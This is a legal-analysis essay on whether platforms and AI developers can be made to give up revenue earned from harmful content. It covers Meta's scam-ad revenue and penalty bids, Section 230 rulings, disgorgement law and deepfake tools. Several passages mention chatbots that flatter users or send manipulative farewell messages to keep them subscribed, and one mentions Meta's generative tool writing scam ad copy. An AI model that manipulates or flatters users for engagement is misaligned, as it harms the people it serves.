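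Meta bans an advertiser when its automated systems estimate at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charges suspicious advertisers below that threshold more to win ad auctions. Meta calls these higher prices "penalty bids," and its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said that in Meta's tests, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly. The penalty works like a government tax on suspicious ads, except that Meta keeps the money, so it earns more from each scam ad that still runs.

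In a document from November 2024, Meta compared its revenue with the likely fines. Scam ads that carried higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, were bringing in $3.5 billion every six months. According to the document, this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." At that rate, Meta would earn $1 billion from these ads, the highest penalty it expected, in about seven weeks. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to. Stone denied that this was company policy.

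A special team at Meta cut the share of Meta's Chinese ad revenue that came from banned ads from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%. In May 2025, staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, mostly under the protection of large Chinese ad agencies. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads.

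Meta says the documents give a selective picture. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive," saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true number was lower but wouldn't provide it. He also said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit, that the China team had always been temporary, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months. According to The Next Web's *Meta projected $16 billion in scam ad revenue* (2026), Meta says it removed 159 million scam ads in 2025 and wants verified advertisers to supply 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%.

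Even if the estimates are right, Meta's attributable revenue from scam ads is probably lower, because another advertiser would usually buy the slot instead. If a scammer pays $10 for a slot that a shoe shop would have bought for $8, the scam ad adds only $2 to Meta's revenue. But scammers' bids also raise the prices honest advertisers pay to outbid them, and the $7 billion leaves out that extra revenue.

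### A claim for the ad revenue

In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, consumers who had fallen for scam ads sued Meta for unjust enrichment, seeking what it had earned from them, and for negligence, unfair competition and breach of contract. The Ninth Circuit ruled in June 2024 that Section 230 barred all of these claims except the contract ones.

The court looked at where each legal duty comes from. In an unjust enrichment claim, the duty comes from how the company got the benefit. Meta got its benefit by letting third parties advertise, which is publishing, so the claim treated Meta as a publisher. In a contract claim, the duty comes from a promise. If Meta promised to moderate ads, it has to keep that promise even though moderating is something publishers do.

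The plaintiffs had also argued that Meta sought out the scammers' business. According to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Suit Over Scam Ads*, the court answered that soliciting and assisting advertisers was "a fundamental part of Meta's business model," as it is for countless other internet companies. The court said this didn't remove the protection without more evidence of Meta's contribution.

The contract claims were still proceeding in September 2025, according to *Meta Can't Ditch Revived Contract Fight Over Scam Ads* (Atkins, 2025). They may achieve little, partly because a company can rewrite its terms of service. Meta also argued in a scam-ad case a year later that its terms "do not promise that Meta will accomplish the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content away from users, according to *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (MediaPost, 2026).

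### Bouck and Suddeth

On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California ruled on two lawsuits over stock scams advertised on Meta's platforms. He let one continue and dismissed the other.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings after ads on Facebook and Instagram led them to WhatsApp groups where scammers promoted the stock. Some ads used the face of Savita Subramanian, a senior Bank of America executive. The shares became nearly worthless. Investors put their losses at more than $300 million, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

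The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reprints much of the ruling. The plaintiffs alleged that the scammers used three Meta tools. Flexible Format chooses the images and layout that Meta predicts will perform best, Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's pictures and text into new combinations, and Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. In their complaint, the plaintiffs counted at least 86 variations of the Subramanian ads.

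Seeborg also described an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10% a week. The tool repeated the offer and added a pitch to people "living paycheck to paycheck," promising steady weekly income from a "proven system." Seeborg reasoned that the tool wouldn't have written such lines without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." If the plaintiffs could prove that Meta's AI had written some of the false statements in the ads they saw, the content would not have come entirely from someone else, and Section 230 wouldn't apply.

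In *Bouck*, Seeborg let claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment proceed, although the Ninth Circuit had thrown out the same kind of unjust enrichment claim in *Calise*. Meta earned its money by selling ads in both cases, but the *Bouck* plaintiffs alleged that Meta had written part of the ads.

The plaintiffs in the other case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, were two Florida financial advisers whose identities scammers had used in ads for a different Chinese stock. They argued that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the case because the scammers alone had decided to use the advisers' likenesses and invent their endorsements. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now* that the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the ads.

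The *Bouck* plaintiffs' success lasted eleven weeks. Meta argued that if it had helped write the ads, as the plaintiffs claimed, then they were suing over Meta's own false statements in connection with a purchase of shares, and a 1998 federal law bars most class actions of that kind under state law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on June 11. Eric Goldman, a law professor who has followed Section 230 for decades, calls this a familiar trap, in which plaintiffs get around Section 230 but lose on the claim itself. His *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) notes that the investors could in theory bring a federal securities claim instead, but it would be hard to plead. In July, another judge dismissed two similar lawsuits against Meta for the same reason as Seeborg.

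When the *Suddeth* plaintiffs amended their complaint, they dropped their claims about the ads and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in private WhatsApp chats, according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta called the concession "fatal." At an August hearing, the judge described Meta's arguments as "very compelling," according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

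### Forrest v. Meta and the missing data

The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest has pursued the co-creation theory longer than anyone else. He found fake cryptocurrency endorsements on Facebook in 2019, complained to the company repeatedly, and sued in 2021. A California state court dismissed the case in 2022, mostly because of Section 230. Forrest amended his complaint, Meta moved the case to federal court, and in 2024 Judge Casey Pitts refused to dismiss all of it. He thought that how much Meta's tools had shaped the finished ads was a factual question. Goldman called the opinion "surprising and troubling" in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*.

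To answer that question, Forrest needs records of what the tools did to each ad. On August 10, 2026, Pitts ruled that Meta had destroyed such data or let it disappear, according to AFP's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026). Meta said it had taken two years to learn that the data existed, which Pitts found "simply not credible." He called the loss of the data gross negligence but did not find that Meta had meant to cause harm. AFP expected a hearing on Meta's immunity by the end of the year. Forrest isn't suing as an investor who bought shares, so the securities law that ended *Bouck* should be less of a problem for him. His case may produce the first full ruling on whether Meta's AI tools make it a co-author of the ads.

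### Suits by officials and a consumer group

Victims who sue have to connect particular ads to particular losses, but public officials can seek penalties for a practice as a whole, which lets them make more use of Meta's internal figures. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, alleging that Meta had "knowingly profited" from scam ads and charged fraudsters extra to run them.

Santa Clara County's lawsuit also focuses on the money. According to BLB&G's *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution Taking On Meta’s Role* (2026), published by one of the law firms representing the county, the complaint cites the $7 billion, the penalty bids and the limit on what enforcement could cost. The county seeks civil penalties, restitution for consumers' losses, and an order to stop the practices. It also alleges that Meta's AI tools helped create and refine the ads, and it will probably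 need that allegation to get past Section 230. The statute doesn't affect federal criminal prosecutions, but Goldman told American Banker that it could block state-law claims like the county's.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued Meta in the local court in Washington, DC. In June 2026 Meta asked the court to throw out the case, citing Section 230 and its terms of service, where it says it doesn't guarantee that its products are safe. The group argues that Meta is stretching a law about open communication to cover paid ads that the company targets and sometimes helps write (Winters, 2026, *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit*). The group filed its reply in July, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

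### A share of every chip purchase

The casino-app cases involve social casino apps, which sell virtual chips for playing simulated slot machines. Players can never cash the chips out, and one plaintiff estimates that he has spent $220,000 on them. Apple, Google and Meta require apps from their stores to use their payment systems, and they keep 30% of every purchase. If that plaintiff bought all his chips through one of these systems, the platform received $66,000 from him.

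Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California separated this revenue from the platforms' publishing in a September order covering all three companies, *In Re* (2025). He reasoned that Section 230 protects the companies when they offer casino apps in their stores, but that processing payments is an ordinary business activity, like hiring workers or paying taxes. A gambling law that forbids processing these payments would apply equally to PayPal, which people don't consider a publisher. Section 230 also did not bar the unjust enrichment claims, because the companies earned their commission by processing payments. In *Calise*, by contrast, Meta earned its money by running ads.

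The companies objected that they would have to examine every app to know which payments to refuse, and Section 230 bars claims that force a platform to monitor content. Davila answered that they could stop processing payments altogether and let developers use someone else's system. Section 230 would bar the claim only if monitoring were the only way to comply, even though the alternative might cost the companies billions of dollars. He quoted the 2021 ruling in *Gonzalez*, in which Google could also have fixed the problem without looking at any videos.

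Davila also sent his order to the Ninth Circuit for early review. Apple (2026) argues in its opening brief that the alleged duty is really a duty not to distribute certain content for pay, and that Section 230 contains no exception for payment processing. Google (2026) likewise argues that distributing content for pay is publishing. This is a serious objection, since a bookshop is still a bookshop when it charges for books. But the stores could sell casino apps without requiring players to buy chips through the stores' own payment systems, so distribution and payment are easier to separate here than in a bookshop. The parties were still filing briefs in July 2026, according to *In re*, a case page from EPIC, a privacy group that supports the plaintiffs.

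The plaintiffs got past Section 230, but Davila has so far dismissed most of their claims on other grounds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Shed Bulk of Claims Over Casino App Commissions* (2025). He dismissed the California claims, including unjust enrichment, because California courts have long refused to settle gambling disputes. In nine other states, gamblers can recover losses only from a "winner," meaning someone who risked losing the bet. The platforms' fixed 30% commission made their revenue easy to trace, but it also kept them outside these laws, because they collect it whether the player wins or loses and so risk nothing.

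Lawsuits over a platform's general business are less successful. In September 2026, a judge in California held that Section 230 barred a case accusing Google of advertising its app store as safe while offering cryptocurrency scam apps, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

### The states' case over teenagers

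In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict young people, hidden the risks and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. A design claim can avoid Section 230 if it rests on the company's duty as a product maker, but not if the feature is itself a way of publishing. Meta appealed early to try to stop the trial. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reported that on August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit said it didn't have jurisdiction yet, because Section 230 is a defense to liability and doesn't prevent a company from being sued.

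The trial opened in Oakland the following week. A lawyer for the states told the jury that Meta had put profits ahead of safety to hook children on its platforms, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. The states used revenue to explain why Meta would hide what it knew. Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry.

Meta settled before the jury reached a decision. On August 26 it agreed to a settlement of about $17 billion and safety features including a "hard cap" on daily time limits, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Meta would pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The agreement covers 51 states and territories and still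 needed court approval when the states announced it.

The states had asked for far more, over $1.4 trillion by Meta's account in a July filing, according to Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026). Spread over ten years, the guaranteed payment comes to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue ($201 billion) each year. As announced, the total depends on what Meta's competitors do, not on what Meta earned from teenagers. The limits on use may matter more, because the less time teenagers spend on Instagram, the fewer ads Meta can show them.

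### The SAFE TECH Act

Senators Mark Warner, Mazie Hirono and Amy Klobuchar introduced the SAFE TECH Act in 2021 and again in 2023. The bill, which Congress hasn't passed, would withdraw Section 230's main protection when a service "has accepted payment to make the speech available," or has created the speech or funded its creation.

Under this bill, Meta could not have used Section 230 against the unjust enrichment claim in *Calise*, because the scammers paid it to run their ads. The victims would not have had to show that Meta wrote anything, or how much it earned from a particular scam, but they would still have had to prove their case.

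The exception would reach well beyond ads. A web host that charges $10 a month takes payment to make its customers' speech available, so it could lose protection for everything they write. A social network that lets people post for free would keep its protection for those posts, even though it earns money by showing ads beside them. The bill would therefore do nothing about scams that nobody pays a platform to show, such as fake dating profiles and Marketplace listings. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users saw 22 billion of these unpaid scam attempts a day, compared with 15 billion scam ads.

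### Revenue or authorship

Seeborg's two March rulings are close to a controlled comparison. Both cases involved Chinese penny stocks, fake endorsements and ads that scammers bought from Meta. Meta earned money the same way in both, but it lost its protection in only one, because the plaintiffs in that case alleged that its AI had written part of the ads. *Calise* is further evidence that revenue alone isn't enough to remove that protection, since a claim aimed directly at Meta's ad revenue failed.

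In *Gonzalez* and the casino cases, the alleged wrong was the transaction itself, whether or not the platform profited from it. Google would have been just as exposed to liability if it had lost money on its alleged payments to ISIS, and Davila's comparison with PayPal would work even for a payment company that charged no fee. So a plaintiff can avoid Section 230 by suing over a payment that the law forbids, but not merely by showing that the platform made money from content someone else created.

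Revenue is more useful as evidence of what a company knew and why it acted. California's rule on aiding and abetting fraud requires actual knowledge, and an employee who worries about losing revenue by blocking rule-breaking ads must know that such ads exist. But a victim may have to show that Meta knew about the particular fraud, not just that fraudulent ads were running. In *Bouck*, Seeborg relied on the ads instead, which he thought were so absurd that a jury could infer Meta's knowledge from their having passed its review. A profit motive can even help the defendant, as it did when the Ninth Circuit decided that Google had acted to make money rather than to terrorize anyone.

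### When the model writes the output

An AI developer is in a weaker position than Meta was in *Bouck*, because a chatbot usually writes the whole answer, whereas Meta's tool reworked a scammer's pitch. Goldman thinks the decision can be read to mean that Section 230 doesn't cover anything new a model generates, although it might still cover text the model copies word for word from a user or another source. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez* that Section 230 wouldn't protect AI-written text.

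*Bouck* is a weak precedent because Seeborg was assuming that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and he dismissed the case before anyone tested them. Goldman told American Banker that *Bouck* and *Forrest* are outliers and that the Ninth Circuit keeps rejecting attempts to get around Section 230 by pointing to algorithms. But those attempts mostly concern software that ranks or recommends what other people wrote. A company would have a harder time arguing that a sentence its own model wrote came from someone else.

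If courts accept this, people suing AI developers won't need to base their claims on revenue to avoid Section 230. Someone harmed by a companion app's farewell message could sue over the message itself. The developer's earnings would still matter for proving motive, for vicarious liability in copyright cases, and for disgorgement if the plaintiff wins.

Parts of an AI company's business could still resemble the older cases. If OpenAI shows an advertiser's own words in ChatGPT, *Calise* would probably protect its ad revenue from an unjust enrichment claim. If its model rewrites the ad, its position is closer to Meta's in *Bouck*. A commission on purchases by AI agents would raise the same question as the casino chip sales did. A companion app whose users design the characters is harder to classify, because a user may write a character's manipulative personality while the model writes the manipulative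 replies.

Seeborg's treatment of automated review may matter as much to developers as his ruling on authorship. Meta argued that it didn't know what was in the ads because software had screened them. Seeborg replied that Meta couldn't claim ignorance on the basis of software it had chosen to use. Many AI developers also use software to check prompts and answers for misuse. If a flag from that software counts as the company's knowledge, a developer that detects probable fraud and keeps serving the customer has a legal problem whether or not it charges extra. Goldman thinks the judge moved too quickly, because it isn't obvious when a company knows about content that only software has reviewed.

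Meta's experience also gives developers a reason not to calculate what a harmful behavior earns. Stone said Meta produced its 10.1% estimate to check that it was planning to spend enough on fighting scams and other abuse, but plaintiffs now cite the company's internal estimates as evidence that it knew what it was earning from fraud. An AI developer could avoid creating similar evidence by never estimating how many subscriptions its model's flattery brings in.

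## Disgorgement: making a developer give up its gain

Before a court can order disgorgement, the plaintiff usually has to prove a legal wrong on some basis other than the developer's earnings. That is often difficult, because no general legal rule prohibits model outputs that flatter users or beg them to stay.

### The rule against profiting from a wrong

US judges often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment* (2011), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the Restatement's first section, a claimant must show that the defendant gained something, that the gain came at the claimant's expense, and that keeping it would be unjust.

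A defendant may have to give up a gain even if it did nothing wrong. If a bank pays $5,000 into the wrong account, the account holder has to return it. An account holder who honestly believed the money was a family gift and spent it on a vacation may be excused, as Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan explain, but one who knew it belonged to someone else does not have that defense.

Section 3 of the Restatement provides that "a person is not permitted to profit by his own wrong." The classic example is *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. No New York statute stopped a murderer from inheriting, but the state's highest court gave Palmer's share to the victim's two daughters.

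Under Section 51, a conscious wrongdoer owes the whole net profit attributable to the wrong, even if the victim lost far less. Conscious wrongdoers include those who go ahead despite a known risk of violating someone's rights. Suppose a developer sells a synthetic voice that imitates an actor. A license would have cost $20,000, and the voice earns $300,000 after expenses. The developer would owe the actor $300,000 if it knew it had no license, but probably only $20,000 if it honestly believed it had one. AI developers test their models before release, so many will have records of the risks they knew about.

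But section 51 applies only when the defendant has interfered with the claimant's legally protected interests in a way the claimant could sue over. A court can't use the section to take a company's profits merely because it dislikes how the company earned them.

### Net profits, for the victims

The most developed US case law on disgorgement comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets. The SEC won orders for $10.8 billion in disgorgement and interest in fiscal year 2025, though a large part came from one long-running case, according to *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026).

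For years, the SEC sometimes took more than a defendant's net profit and sent the money to the Treasury. The Supreme Court restricted this in *Liu v. SEC* (2020). Charles Liu and his wife raised nearly $27 million from Chinese investors to build a cancer treatment center in California but spent most of it on other things, including marketing and salaries. The trial court ordered them to hand over almost everything they had raised. The Supreme Court held that disgorgement may not exceed the wrongdoer's net profits and must generally go to the victims. Courts must therefore subtract legitimate business expenses, but not costs that were merely part of the fraud. In 2021, Congress expressly authorized the SEC to seek disgorgement.

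Ongkaruck Sripetch, who had taken part in a penny-stock fraud, argued that the SEC also had to prove that investors had lost money before it could obtain disgorgement. The appeals courts had disagreed with one another on this point, and the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* on June 4, 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that courts had traditionally taken from a wrongdoer "the gain attributable to his invasion of the plaintiff's legally protected interests" without requiring proof of financial loss. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Sripetch didn't dispute that he had invaded such interests, so the justices had little reason to define the limits of those interests.

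*Sripetch* is a securities case and doesn't bind a state court hearing a claim against an AI company. Still, its reasoning comes from general principles and would help some victims of AI. A teenager whose classmate makes a fake nude of her may lose no money. If the law protects her likeness or privacy, the reasoning in *Sripetch* suggests that the lack of financial loss shouldn't stop her from claiming someone's profit.

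The decision is less helpful when nobody can find the victims. The justices still have not decided whether the SEC may keep money that it can't feasibly return to investors. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) gives the example of insider trading, where the SEC usually can't identify the people on the losing side. A company whose tool produced a fake political video would likewise be unable to identify the voters who believed it, although a companion app's developer has a list of the subscribers the app manipulated.

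The right to a jury is also unsettled. In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that SEC disgorgement is now a legal remedy rather than an equitable one, which would entitle defendants to a jury trial. Patterson Belknap's *Supreme Court Reaffirms Disgorgement in Sripetch, But Jury Question Looms* lists the conflicting appeals decisions he cited from 2022 and 2023. If courts took his view and applied it to AI cases, jurors might have to decide how much of a chatbot's subscription income came from its flattery of users.

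### What the FTC and private plaintiffs can't take

The FTC is the US agency most likely to pursue a deceptive chatbot, but it has less power than the SEC to recover the profits. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court reviewed a $1.27 billion order that the FTC had won against Scott Tucker's payday-lending business under a provision that lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. The Court unanimously held that this provision allows a court to stop a practice but not to order restitution or disgorgement.

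The FTC can still recover money for consumers in other ways. It can sue over violations of its rules, or it can win an administrative case and then go to court, where it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Either way, the court can award only enough to redress consumers' injuries. If a companion app made more from deceptive farewell messages than its users lost, the FTC would have trouble recovering the difference.

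California, where many AI companies are based, has an unfair competition law that covers almost any unlawful or unfair business practice. But in *Korea Supply Co. v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), the state's supreme court refused to let a private plaintiff use it to take a defendant's profits. Korea Supply said it had lost a commission of more than $30 million because a competitor won a military contract with bribes and sexual favors. The court held that a private plaintiff can recover only money or property in which it has an ownership interest under the law, and the profits had never belonged to Korea Supply.

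Under that rule, a subscriber might get back a $20 fee she paid because of a chatbot's deception, but she couldn't claim what advertisers paid to appear in her chats. The teenager in the fake nude would get nothing under this law, because her classmate paid for the tool. Since 2024, however, California has allowed its attorney general to seek disgorgement in unfair competition cases.

### Three kinds of harmful personalization

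Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan want courts to use unjust enrichment against social media platforms in three situations. The easiest case is illegal discrimination in advertising. A landlord might tell a platform to hide a housing ad from an ethnic group, or to target zip codes that correlate closely with race. The platform's own software can also discriminate. When researchers placed ads for supermarket cashier jobs with neutral targeting, Facebook showed them mostly to women. Platforms can profit from this discrimination because they charge more for well-targeted ads. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan treat any such profit as unjust because discrimination in housing and job ads is already illegal.

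They would also take away the profits companies make by exploiting vulnerable users. Their main example is the dangerous "challenge" videos that spread among children, such as one that encourages viewers to choke themselves until they pass out. They also discuss human trafficking on Facebook. The company had known since at least 2018 that traffickers used its services, and an internal report found that it had sold more than $150,000 of ads that helped traffickers sell and exploit victims. The company acted only when Apple threatened to remove its apps from the App Store.

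The broadest category is socially harmful personalization, which includes recommending false, extreme or divisive content that damages democracy. It does not require an individual victim, and much of the content is legal.

The authors argue that almost any user could sue, because the platform makes its money by misusing users' data. One user's share would be tiny, so users would have to sue as a class. The person leading the case would receive a reward, and the court would divide most of the money equally among users. If that is impractical, the court could send the money to a related charity, such as one that teaches online safety, or order the platform to provide free services or discounts. State attorneys general and nonprofits could also sue.

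The sums per person can be very small. *Wired* found that Meta earned at least $30.3 million from ads placed by deceptive networks of accounts that it later removed, which is about 13 cents for each of Facebook's roughly 240 million US users. Class actions are therefore essential, but many consumer apps require users to give them up and take disputes to private arbitration, though those terms don't bind an attorney general.

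The paper argues for a flexible standard over a list of banned practices because a platform can adjust its software to get around a list. It also argues that companies have less influence over courts than over regulators. Both arguments apply to AI models, which change even faster than recommendation algorithms. The paper's examples apply too, since a model could steer housing offers by race, exploit a lonely teenager or promote conspiracy theories.

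### Four gains from deepfakes

Gordon-Tapiero (2025), in *Unreal and Unjust*, applies the argument to companies that develop or offer tools for making deepfakes (realistic but false images, video, audio or text). She would have courts target these companies because victims often can't identify who made a deepfake but can usually find the company that supplied the tool easily. Victims could sue alone or as a class, and attorneys general or advocacy groups could sue when victims can't or won't.

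She names four ways in which the companies gain:

- **Company value.** A successful generator raises the value of the company that owns it. OpenAI, which developed the video generator Sora, was worth $300 billion in March 2025.
- **Savings on safeguards.** A company saves money if it doesn't build watermarks or other protections into its tool.
- **User data.** The text, images and recordings that users submit can help train the company's next model, which may attract more users.
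- **Subscription fees.** Paying customers get faster service, better models, longer videos or, from at least one company, output without a watermark.

Of these revenue sources, subscription fees are the easiest to connect with a harmful behavior, at least when an app makes only sexual images of real people. At a general-purpose company, a court would have to isolate the fees of customers who subscribed for such images. The watermark on a free plan is often just the company's logo, so a fee for removing it is not necessarily a charge for a harmful feature.

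Savings can count as enrichment, and a court can add them to the fees. If a filter would have cost $1 million and driven away customers worth $3 million, the company is $4 million better off without it. But the claimant needs some reason why the company should have had the filter, because every company saves money on precautions it doesn't take, including useless ones. The saving is much easier to call unjust where a statute requires a watermark or a court has found a tool defective without one.

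When a developer uses user data to improve its next model, the improvement comes from the combined material of millions of people, most of whom aren't making harmful deepfakes. A victim whose photo a stranger uploaded would therefore have great difficulty putting a price on the photo's contribution.

### Can a court take a higher valuation?

Including company value makes the potential award enormous, which is probably why Gordon-Tapiero lists it first. Of the gains listed, company value also fits disgorgement least well.

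A court that awarded both the profits from a behavior and the valuation those profits support would take the same money twice, because a valuation is what investors think a company's future profits are worth. Suppose investors value an image company at ten times its annual profit, and producing fake nude images of real people adds $5 million a year to that profit. The behavior then adds about $50 million to the valuation. If a court orders the company to stop, most of that $50 million disappears without anyone having to hand it over. It also disappears if the court lets the company continue but takes the $5 million every year.

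The increase in share value also belongs to the shareholders, so the company has no extra $50 million to pay out. Under *Liu*, an award in an SEC case can't exceed net profits. An early investor who has sold shares at the higher price has the cash, but a victim would have to sue that investor and show that the cash came from the behavior.

Valuing one part of a company is even harder. Gordon-Tapiero values Google's DeepMind at $67.05 billion, but her footnote cites the stock page of DeepMind Platform, a company listed in South Korea. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet and has no share price of its own. A court assessing a single model behavior would have to value something much smaller than a division.

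Her argument doesn't depend on valuations, however, because a court could still take fees and saved costs, which would usually be enough to make a single-purpose app unprofitable.

### At whose expense?

The law usually doesn't require the claimant to have lost money, but it does require a link between the defendant's gain and the claimant. A subscriber who paid for an app because it deceived her has an obvious link, since the money was hers. A person shown in a deepfake has a less direct link, because the company's income came from its customer and she may never have heard of the company.

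Gordon-Tapiero answers that such companies profit through other people's losses, partly because the power to harm someone attracts some customers. That is convincing for an app that advertises its ability to undress classmates, but less so for a video editor that a few customers misuse.

Section 44 of the Restatement offers a firmer basis for disgorgement. It covers a defendant who gains from a conscious violation of someone's protected interests, including a violation by another person, unless competing legal aims make liability inappropriate. If a boy knowingly violates a classmate's privacy with a paid image tool, the company that sells the tool has gained from his wrong. She wouldn't have to prove that the company had the power to stop him, which vicarious liability would require. A court could still refuse to order disgorgement if it thought the rule would endanger useful general-purpose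 tools, and it would probably also hesitate if the company's only gain was an ordinary monthly fee.

Harm to society is a bigger problem. Both proposals treat society as a victim when political lies weaken trust in elections. Both let an attorney general bring the case, but that doesn't establish whose rights the company violated. No one has a general legal right to live in a less polarized country. The SEC didn't face this problem in *Sripetch* because it sued under a statute and on behalf of identifiable investors.

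The paper cites the unjust enrichment claims that around 40 state attorneys general brought against tobacco companies. But those states had paid to treat sick smokers, so they could argue that the companies had profited at the expense of state budgets. A state has no comparable expense when citizens stop believing what they see. The main tobacco cases also ended in settlements, so they are weak evidence of what a court would have awarded.

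A legislature could solve the problem by making the conduct illegal and letting the attorney general take the profits. But the plaintiff would then rely on the new statute and wouldn't need to stretch the older doctrine.

### How much does "unjust" cover?

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan say a claimant must meet a high standard, and that "not just any gain that makes one feel slightly uncomfortable" will count. They leave courts to define that standard case by case, because they think any single rule would be arbitrary at this stage.

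Her later article on deepfakes answers briefly that it is "unjust and unsustainable" for a few companies to earn immense profits at the expense of victims and society, and blames the companies' dangerous design choices. The same could be said of alcohol, gambling or fast cars. Judges often develop open-ended standards, such as negligence, but in negligence cases they can at least compare what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done. A rule against profiting unjustly would give little guidance to a developer deciding how warm to make a chatbot's personality.

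*Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, by Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, classifies enrichment as rightful, wrongful or merely unjust. Enrichment is rightful if the recipient paid for the benefit or the giver waived payment. For example, a homeowner who chooses to install security cameras without asking her neighbors to contribute can't charge them for their extra safety. Enrichment is wrongful if the recipient got the benefit through a crime or another violation of someone's rights, and a court can then take all the resulting profits. It is merely unjust if nobody did wrong but the recipient has no right to keep the benefit for free. For example, a doctor who treats an unconscious stranger is entitled to a normal fee for her work, not to the value of the stranger's life.

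They put AI training in the last group. They avoid disgorgement here because, together with copyright's other heavy remedies, it could make developing AI too expensive. Instead, they think developers should pay roughly market value for the work of writers and artists, because developers benefited from it and its creators never agreed to give it away. The creators couldn't stop the training or take the developer's profits.

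This claim concerns what goes into a model rather than how the model behaves. A developer would owe a novelist the same amount whether its chatbot became honest or manipulative, so the claim wouldn't tie the developer's payments to revenue from a model behavior, even though people often discuss it alongside claims that would.

The classification also exposes a gap in the other proposals. If a platform or chatbot does something harmful but legal, the company's enrichment isn't wrongful in this sense, so it would usually owe a fair price rather than its whole profit. A fair price for being manipulated into staying in a chat is hard to imagine. Sexual images of real people often do involve a wrong, because the person who makes or shares them may be violating privacy law or a criminal statute. Flattery usually doesn't, unless the developer has lied about the product or broken a specific law on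 chatbots.

Contracts make claims by users harder. Under the Restatement, a user can't claim unjust enrichment over anything a valid contract covers. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot under its terms of service has made a contract, and that contract entitles the developer to the money. The user would need grounds to set the contract aside, such as fraud. A child has a better chance, because minors can usually cancel their contracts.

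### Garcia and other claims against AI companies

The best-known claim of this kind over a model's behavior is Megan Garcia's. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.ai. Her suit included a products liability claim and a claim for unjust enrichment, which was based on the subscription fees he had paid and the personal data the company had obtained from him.

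On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, let that count and most of the others proceed, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. This early ruling didn't decide whether the company had been unjustly enriched, or by how much. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, as did several other families who had sued over chatbots, without disclosing the terms.

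*Garcia* therefore shows that a judge may allow such a claim when the child harmed was also the paying customer, but it doesn't establish how much the claim is worth. A $9.99 monthly subscription comes to about $120 a year, which is trivial compared with the loss of a son. Any substantial award would have had to come from the value of his data or the company's profits on other users. The products liability and negligence claims were worth far more to the family because they were based on harm.

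Most of the other unjust enrichment claims against AI companies concern training data, and many have failed. Li and Lee (2026), in *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data*, found that US courts often hold that copyright law preempts these claims, meaning it displaces a state-law claim over the same copying. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of writers lost their unjust enrichment claim in February 2024 for a different reason. The judge, using a much narrower idea of "unjust" than Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan's, said they hadn't alleged that OpenAI obtained the benefit through fraud, mistake, coercion or request.

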